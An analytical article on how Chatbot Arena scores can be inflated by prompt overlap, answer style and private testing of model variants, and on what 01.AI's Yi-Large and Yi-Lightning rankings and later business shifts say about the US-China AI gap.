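All of this assumes that Chatbot Arena scores measure something useful. Huang argued at the briefing that they do. The questions in an ordinary benchmark are fixed, he said, so a company can generate training data that resembles them and raise its score on that one skill. Chatbot Arena's prompts come from real users and keep changing, so he said nobody can predict them or train for them.

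Singh and colleagues later found that the prompts are more predictable than that. Most of the audit team works at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and the team had access to the prompts those models received. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January 2025, or 9% if close paraphrases are included.

They also tested whether training on such data helps by fine-tuning the same 7-billion-parameter model three times, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples drawn from Chatbot Arena. A language model compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% to 49.9%. Scores on the MMLU exam were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the model got better at Arena prompts without becoming more knowledgeable.

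Arena, which runs the leaderboard, objected that this experiment used a fixed test and a machine judge, so it could not show how much a model would gain in live voting. The objection is fair about the size of the effect, but it does little to support Huang's argument, because the test prompts came from real users and training on similar prompts clearly helped.

01.AI could have collected prompts from Chatbot Arena, because a company that serves its model through its own API sees every prompt the model receives there, and in May 2024 01.AI was the only host of Yi-Large. Those prompts would have been useful for its next model, but they came too late for the version of Yi-Large already being ranked. There is no public evidence that 01.AI trained Yi-Large on Arena data from other sources.

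### The effect of style

A model can also win votes by the way it presents an answer. In August 2024, LMSYS tried to separate style from content by adding four features to the ranking calculation: length, headers, bold text and lists. With length alone, the formula becomes

**chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B + γz))**

where ξ is each model's strength, as before, z is the difference in length divided by the combined length (then rescaled), and γ is the weight that voters give to it. Dividing by the combined length means that 20 extra tokens matter a lot in a 40-token answer and hardly at all in a 520-token one.

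Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headers and bold text. If the rescaling sets a typical difference in length to 1, as is usual, an answer longer by that amount gains the equivalent of about 43 Arena points, nearly the whole gap between Yi-Large and GPT-4o.

Some ranks changed a lot when LMSYS controlled for style. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and GPT-4-1106-preview from 16th to 11th. LMSYS warned that the correction may go too far, since the extra explanation in a longer answer can make it better. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later found that tone and emoji affect votes as well.

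None of the 20 models in LMSYS's August comparison came from 01.AI, so it gives no style-corrected score for Yi-Large. But there are reasons to suspect that style raised Yi-Large's Arena score. Most of its lead on AlpacaEval came from longer answers, and Claude 3 Opus, which had about the same Arena score in May, did much better on MMLU-Pro, where style doesn't affect the score. GPT-4-1106-preview, the model used to calculate the six-month gap, gained from the correction, so Yi-Large would have needed a similar gain to stay 12 points behind.

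*Why machines will still not rule the world*, a sceptical paper from October 2026, argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive a model's answers are to typical users on typical queries. This is too strong as a description of the 2024 votes, since experts who checked the facts often agreed with the crowd, but it is more accurate about what separates models that are only a few points apart.

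### Private testing and the Arena's reply

The most serious charge in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is that a company could enter several versions of a model under code names before release, see how each one scored, and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues found 27 such versions from Meta in the lead-up to its Llama 4 release in 2025.

Picking the best score inflates it even if all the versions are equally good, because the winner is partly the luckiest. The paper estimates the gain as

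**expected gain ≈ σ × √(2 ln N)**

where N is the number of versions and σ is the random error in each score, about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. With 3,000 votes each, σ is 6.3 points, and picking the best of 50 identical versions gains about 18. (The formula overshoots somewhat. The exact figure for 50 draws from a normal distribution is about 14.) Arena put the gain at around 11 points in the same situation and said that it disappears as new votes come in. On the effect of luck alone, then, the two sides are not far apart.

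They disagree much more about versions that really differ. If true scores typically vary by 20 points, the paper's estimate of the gain from testing 50 versions is about 56 points, and most of that gain remains however many people vote. Arena replied that a better version deserves its higher score and that helping companies find it is good. That is reasonable if votes reflect quality, but if a company is choosing the version whose style voters like most, its score rises and customers may not benefit.

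The paper's larger numbers need some caution, as it gives the simulated gain as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. Arena also pointed out that the result depends on a spread the researchers chose. Their live experiment was small. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, well within the margin of error, while two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097.

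Singh and colleagues also objected to unequal access. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models shared less than 30%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that any company may test as many versions as capacity allows. It added that its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024. The NeurIPS conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still calls the practice undisclosed.

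None of this is known to have affected Yi-Large. The researchers began looking for private models in January 2025, more than seven months after Yi-Large was ranked. They found one from Alibaba, one from StepFun (another Chinese company) and none from 01.AI, but they could not trace 14 others. The March 2024 policy would have allowed 01.AI to test several versions before May. Even if it had tested ten equally good versions and picked the one with the highest score, the expected gain would have been only about 10 points, too little to change Lee's claim of a six-month gap.

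### The preview and the model on sale

Singh and colleagues noted that Chatbot Arena does not guarantee that a ranked model matches the one on sale. Huang said that the two were identical in Yi-Large's case, so the ranked model had no special tuning for coding. Its second place in coding was therefore a surprise.

If 01.AI did change the model later, the Arena-Hard-Auto results give a rough idea of how much it lost. If the scores are read as win rates against the same opponent, the preview's lead over the plain "yi-large" entry is equivalent to about 29 Arena points, although people might have voted differently from the machine judge. Taken at face value, that difference would put the later version at about 1210, still ahead of the first GPT-4. GPT-4-1106-preview would remain the oldest American model ahead of it, so Lee's method would still give a gap of six months. The estimate that assumes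 steady progress would rise from nearly eight months to eleven.

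## Reception, later models and 01.AI's retreat from pretraining, June 2024 to December 2026

In July 2024, Tobin and Metz cited the Arena result, a video generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou and Alibaba's open-weight models in the New York Times as evidence that China was catching up. Lee told them the belief that China lacked the talent or technology to compete was "simply wrong".

Yi-Large was an odd example for the Times article, which argued that openly shared code had sped up Chinese AI, because the model was closed. The article also recalled the Llama dispute and then introduced Yi-Large as a new version of the company's technology, so readers could easily confuse it with the earlier model in that dispute. Tom's Hardware's summary of the article, *Chinese AI built off open-source code matches American tech in chatbot benchmark*, confused the two and called Yi-Large itself "based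 on open-source technology". It also said Yi-Large scored "nearly as well" as Llama 3, although Yi-Large had beaten Llama 3 on the Arena.

Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, told the Times that Chinese companies were good at "replicating and improving what the U.S. already has" but less good at inventing something new. Leaderboard rankings can't show whether he is right, because a model built entirely with borrowed methods can still win votes. Later events fit his view fairly well. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model designed for advanced reasoning, in September 2024, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek followed with its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’* that Lee conceded in November 2026 that it was valid to doubt China's ability to make breakthroughs and said the US was "way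 ahead" there.

Grace Shao, a communications consultant, was more sceptical. In *A trip to Shanghai’s AI mega-conference*, Shao (2024) agreed with Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, that China was at least two years behind. Even the harshest reading of the Arena scores puts the gap at only 14 months, the time Yi-Large took to pass the first GPT-4. Her evidence was mostly about products, such as an image generator that gave a baby bright fuchsia skin. She also argued that Chinese models can learn only from data inside the Great Firewall. This was wrong about 01.AI, which trained on text in several languages. Her point about the shortage of advanced chips was stronger, and Lee made the same point a few months later.

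### Yi-Lightning

01.AI's Chinese rivals soon released new open-weight models. Alibaba released Qwen2 in June 2024 and Qwen2.5 in September, and DeepSeek released V2.5 by the autumn and V3 in December. 01.AI responded with Yi-Lightning, which joined Chatbot Arena in sixth place on 16 October 2024.

Yi-Lightning saves computation with a mixture-of-experts design, which 01.AI had also planned for Yi-XLarge. Most of its layers process only nearby words, and the layers that process the whole text share some of their stored results, which cuts the memory needed for long texts by up to 82.8%. These savings help explain the price of RMB 0.99 per million tokens, about a twentieth of Yi-Large's price in May. Lee said 01.AI still made a small profit at that price.

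Yi-Lightning scored 1287 on the Arena, against 1285 for the May version of GPT-4o. Lee said that Yi-Lightning had surpassed GPT-4o, but a two-point lead implies an expected win rate of 50.3%, which is effectively a tie. Yi-Lightning was still a big improvement on Yi-Large, which had been 48 points behind the same version of GPT-4o in June.

01.AI's *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) presents the other results with unusual candor. A program can check the answers to the first four tests in the table, and GPT-4o grades the answers to the last four.

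| Test | Yi-Large-preview | Yi-Lightning | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 43.8 | 50.9 | 51.9 | 49.1 |
| MATH | 62.6 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 82.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 75.6 | 83.5 | 90.5 | 86.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 79.3 | 81.9 | 87.6 | 86.0 |
| WildBench | 55.3 | 65.1 | 59.3 | 59.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 79.1 | 91.8 | 92.9 | 90.5 |
| AlignBench | 7.20 | 7.54 | 7.59 | 7.51 |
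| MT-Bench | 8.32 | 8.75 | 8.59 | 8.62 |

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 beat Yi-Lightning on three of the four checkable tests and lost to it on all four judged ones. 01.AI reported a "notable disparity" between such benchmarks and human votes, and attributed it to having paid more attention to its staff's assessments than to test scores. In mathematics, for example, it had not forced the model to end its answers in the format that automatic graders expect. That explanation doesn't fit the results very well, because Yi-Lightning matched GPT-4o in mathematics and had its biggest shortfalls in programming and in following instructions.

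The training method is a likelier cause. 01.AI trained a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, using the same Bradley-Terry formula that turns Arena votes into scores. Yi-Lightning then wrote 16 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and 01.AI trained Yi-Lightning to favour the better one. The report calls this kind of training "key to" the model's Arena performance. Such training is legitimate, because customers also want answers they like, but a company that trains for preference should expect to do better in votes than in exams. 01.AI instead drew the more convenient conclusion that the exams needed rethinking.

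By 01.AI's own figures in the same table, the Yi-Large preview was 13 points behind GPT-4o in mathematics and 15 behind in programming, where it had tied for second place on the Arena.

At the Yi-Lightning launch, Lee also answered rumours that some of China's six leading model start-ups had stopped pretraining. He said 01.AI "will never abandon pre-training", according to TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024). He thought the six had enough money to continue, because a training run cost 01.AI only three to four million dollars.

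### From training models to selling systems

The promise lasted a few months, until 01.AI handed most of its model-training and computing-infrastructure staff to Alibaba in early 2025, according to *一个AI时代的旧神，换个马甲就能赚钱？* (2026), a critical essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Lee said a third of the desks were empty afterwards. Morale was so low that he asked the remaining employees to look at him and smile when they passed him in the corridor.

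Lee has since described the decision as a business calculation. He told Huxiu in June 2026 that training base models was a war of resources that a few companies would win, so he asked how much money it would take to come first and how likely that was. Semafor's *Chinese startup founded by AI pioneer eyes potential IPO* (2026) adds that he blamed the "DeepSeek moment" of 2025 for changing the economics of training. He now thinks building models from scratch makes sense only for a few companies with almost unlimited resources.

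The training run's $3 million cost doesn't contradict this, because that sum could have covered little beyond the chips. Lee said the run had used 2,000 GPUs for a month and a half, which is about 2.2 million GPU-hours at roughly $1.40 each. A company also has to pay its researchers and run many experiments that fail. DeepSeek's decision to give its weights away probably mattered more than cost, because a company that can download a strong model for free has much less reason to train its own.

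Four of the six start-ups, Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun, still train general models. Zhipu and MiniMax have listed on the stock market, and investors value Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, at about RMB 330 billion. Only 01.AI and Baichuan, which turned to medicine, stopped. So DeepSeek didn't make it impossible for a Chinese start-up to continue, though 01.AI had raised less outside money than its rivals and may have had fewer options.

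01.AI now adapts open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM for companies and governments. Lee cites the example of Palantir, an American company that connects its customers' scattered data and builds decision-making software that uses it. He compares a general model to a brilliant new graduate who knows nothing about the firm. 01.AI therefore maps who reports to whom, which data matter and who makes each decision, and the model works from that map. Its customers include the city governments of Wuhan and Neijiang. 01.AI also has a joint venture with the Thai conglomerate CP Group that uses AI on poultry farms.

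Lee does much of the selling himself. He said he had met more than 100 chief executives in a year, about half of them outside China, and that 10% to 15% of such approaches led to a sale. In October 2024 he said 01.AI had given up on business customers abroad because a start-up could not run subsidiaries in many countries, but by 2026 customers abroad brought in about half its revenue.

01.AI grew quickly, according to company figures that come mostly from Lee. In 2025 it had orders of about RMB 500 million (roughly $70 million) and audited revenue of RMB 250 million. By May 2026 the year's orders had passed RMB 1.5 billion, the lower end of the full-year target, and Lee hoped to break even. At the 2025 ratio of revenue to orders, RMB 1.5 billion in orders would produce about RMB 750 million in revenue.

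The Huxiu essay argues that the business may not last, because customers are buying Lee's reputation and each contract still needs a lot of custom work. An earlier generation of Chinese AI companies had the same problem. SenseTime, for example, lost RMB 4.3 billion in 2024 on revenue of RMB 3.8 billion. Lee replies that AI has made custom work cheap, since his engineers can turn a demonstration into a usable product in between a day and two months. Neither side can prove its case until 01.AI publishes full accounts, which it will have to do for the Hong Kong listing it plans for 2027. *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* (Stanciuc, 2026) also gives 2027 as the date for the listing.

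In September 2026, 01.AI stopped offering trials and API access on its public model platform. On 28 October it signed an agreement with state-backed investors in Hangzhou, who are putting in hundreds of millions of yuan. In return, 01.AI will move its headquarters to the city's Linping district, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions* (2026).

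### The gap in Arena points

Stanford's AI Index has tracked the US-China gap on the Arena since 2024, but it switched from the ordinary scores in its 2025 edition to style-corrected scores in its 2026 edition.

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap | American model's expected win rate | Corrected for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | probably GPT-4 Turbo | probably Yi-34B-Chat | 103 | 64% | No |
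| June 2024 | GPT-4o | Yi-Large-preview | 48 | 57% | No |
| February 2025 | Google's best model | DeepSeek's best model | 23 | 53% | No |
| February 2025 | o1 (OpenAI) | DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 51% | Yes |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview (ByteDance) | 39 | 56% | Yes |

The models in the first row are inferred, because Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives the January 2024 gap as 9.26% without naming them. If 103 points is 9.26% of the Chinese score, that score was about 1112 and the American one 1215. In December 2023, Yi-34B-Chat had 1102 and GPT-4 Turbo 1217. The comparison therefore probably starts with Yi-34B-Chat, 01.AI's earlier model.

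The later chart, in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), does not label Yi-Large. For mid-2024, it labels the Chinese line with GLM-4-0520, a Zhipu model, which suggests that this model scored higher than Yi-Large after the correction for style. This is the best available evidence that style had helped Yi-Large rank first among Chinese models.

The gap grew from 5 points to 39 in 13 months by the 2026 edition's own figures, though the edition describes it as "effectively closed". February 2025 was an unusually close month, so the underlying trend is less steep. Still, users in March 2026 preferred the best American model to the best Chinese one about as often as they had preferred GPT-4o to Yi-Large in June 2024. The correction for style makes this comparison rough, but it does not suggest that the gap has nearly closed.

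The edition's percentage, 2.7%, makes the 39-point gap look smaller than it is. Expected win rates depend only on the differences between Arena scores. Subtracting 1,000 points from every model's score would leave those rates unchanged but raise the percentage gap to 8.4%.

The point gap can also be converted roughly into months. The best American score rose by 98 points between February 2025 and March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, gaining 39 points takes a little over five months. Like the estimate of nearly eight months for Yi-Large, this assumes steady progress.

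### Why tests of tasks give other answers

Bloomberg Intelligence, the news company's research arm, found a larger gap over much of the same period. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's measure of the gap averaged 10% to 15% over the year to spring 2026, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July persuaded Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea that Zhipu's success "was not a one-off". In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, another record low. The Chinese state owns the newspaper, so an independent source for that figure would be useful.

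These percentages can't be compared directly with the Arena's, and the tests also reward different things. If both models in an Arena contest handle an ordinary request well, the vote depends on taste, even if one is much stronger on difficult work. Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. A voter comparing single steps would hardly notice the difference between a model that gets each step right 99% of the time and one that does so 98% of the time. But if a job takes 50 steps with no chance to correct a mistake, the first model would finish 61% of such jobs (0.99^50) and the second 36% (0.98^50).

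Exams can also understate the gap between models when scores approach full marks, because the stronger model has little room to score higher. The 2025 AI Index found that the American lead over Chinese models fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later on MMLU, an older exam, and from 31.6 to 3.7 on HumanEval. On MMMU, which tests college-level problems with images, the lead was still 8.1 points. Some of the fall was nevertheless due to real progress.

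Headlines have reflected these developments less. The full headline of the Associated Press article *As the world debates the risks of AI* (September 2026) describes China as closing the technology gap, in almost the same words as the New York Times headline of July 2024.

### Lee's own estimates

Lee has given a figure for the gap at least seven times since March 2024.

| Date | Lee's estimate | What he was comparing |
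|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | under 12 months | 01.AI and companies like OpenAI |
| May 2024 | 6 months | Yi-Large and the best American models |
| September 2024 | 6 to 9 months | top Chinese companies and American ones |
| October 2024 | 5 months | Yi-Lightning and GPT-4o |
| March 2025 | 3 months in some core technologies | China and the US after DeepSeek-R1 |
| September 2026 | 6 months | Chinese open-weight models and the best models |
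| November 2026 | 6 to 12 months | Chinese open-weight models and the biggest American companies' |

Lee's estimate of how far behind 01.AI began has also varied. In March 2024 he told Fortune that it was eight years, and two months later he said seven to ten.

Lee's autumn 2024 figures differ mostly because he was measuring different things. In September he was talking about top Chinese companies in general, and he put weaker ones about 15 months behind, according to NBC DFW. The five months he gave in October was the time from GPT-4o's release to the day Yi-Lightning matched it. American companies had released newer models by then, including o1-preview, so this was a flattering way to measure the gap. Lee didn't expect to shorten it further. He said American rivals were training on 100,000 GPUs and 01.AI on 2,000, and that staying about six months behind would already be a good result.

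His most optimistic estimate, a gap of three months, came after DeepSeek's success. Free Malaysia Today's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder* (2025) quotes him as saying that China had been six to nine months behind "in everything" but was now ahead in some areas, such as infrastructure software engineering. That winter's style-corrected Arena scores, which show a gap of 5 points, support his estimate.

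Lee returned to the six-month estimate in a Bloomberg interview, which the Chinese portal ifeng reported on 4 September 2026 in *李开复：中国AI将赢得全球覆盖战，靠开源和极致效率* (2026). He said Chinese open-weight models offered the best performance of six months earlier at a third of the price, and compared them to Android phones and the American models to iPhones. Capgemini's undated interview *Open vs. closed AI models* gives a similar estimate of six to nine months, with Chinese models 90% to 95% as capable for less than a tenth of the training cost.

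Lee had a reason to give low estimates of China's lag in 2024, when he was selling models that competed with OpenAI's. He still has some interest in a low estimate, because 01.AI builds its products on Chinese open-weight models, but the company no longer has a leaderboard ranking to defend. His latest estimate, six to 12 months, is also his longest since March 2024. If it is right, Chinese companies have kept pace with a much faster American industry for two and a half years but have not narrowed the gap.
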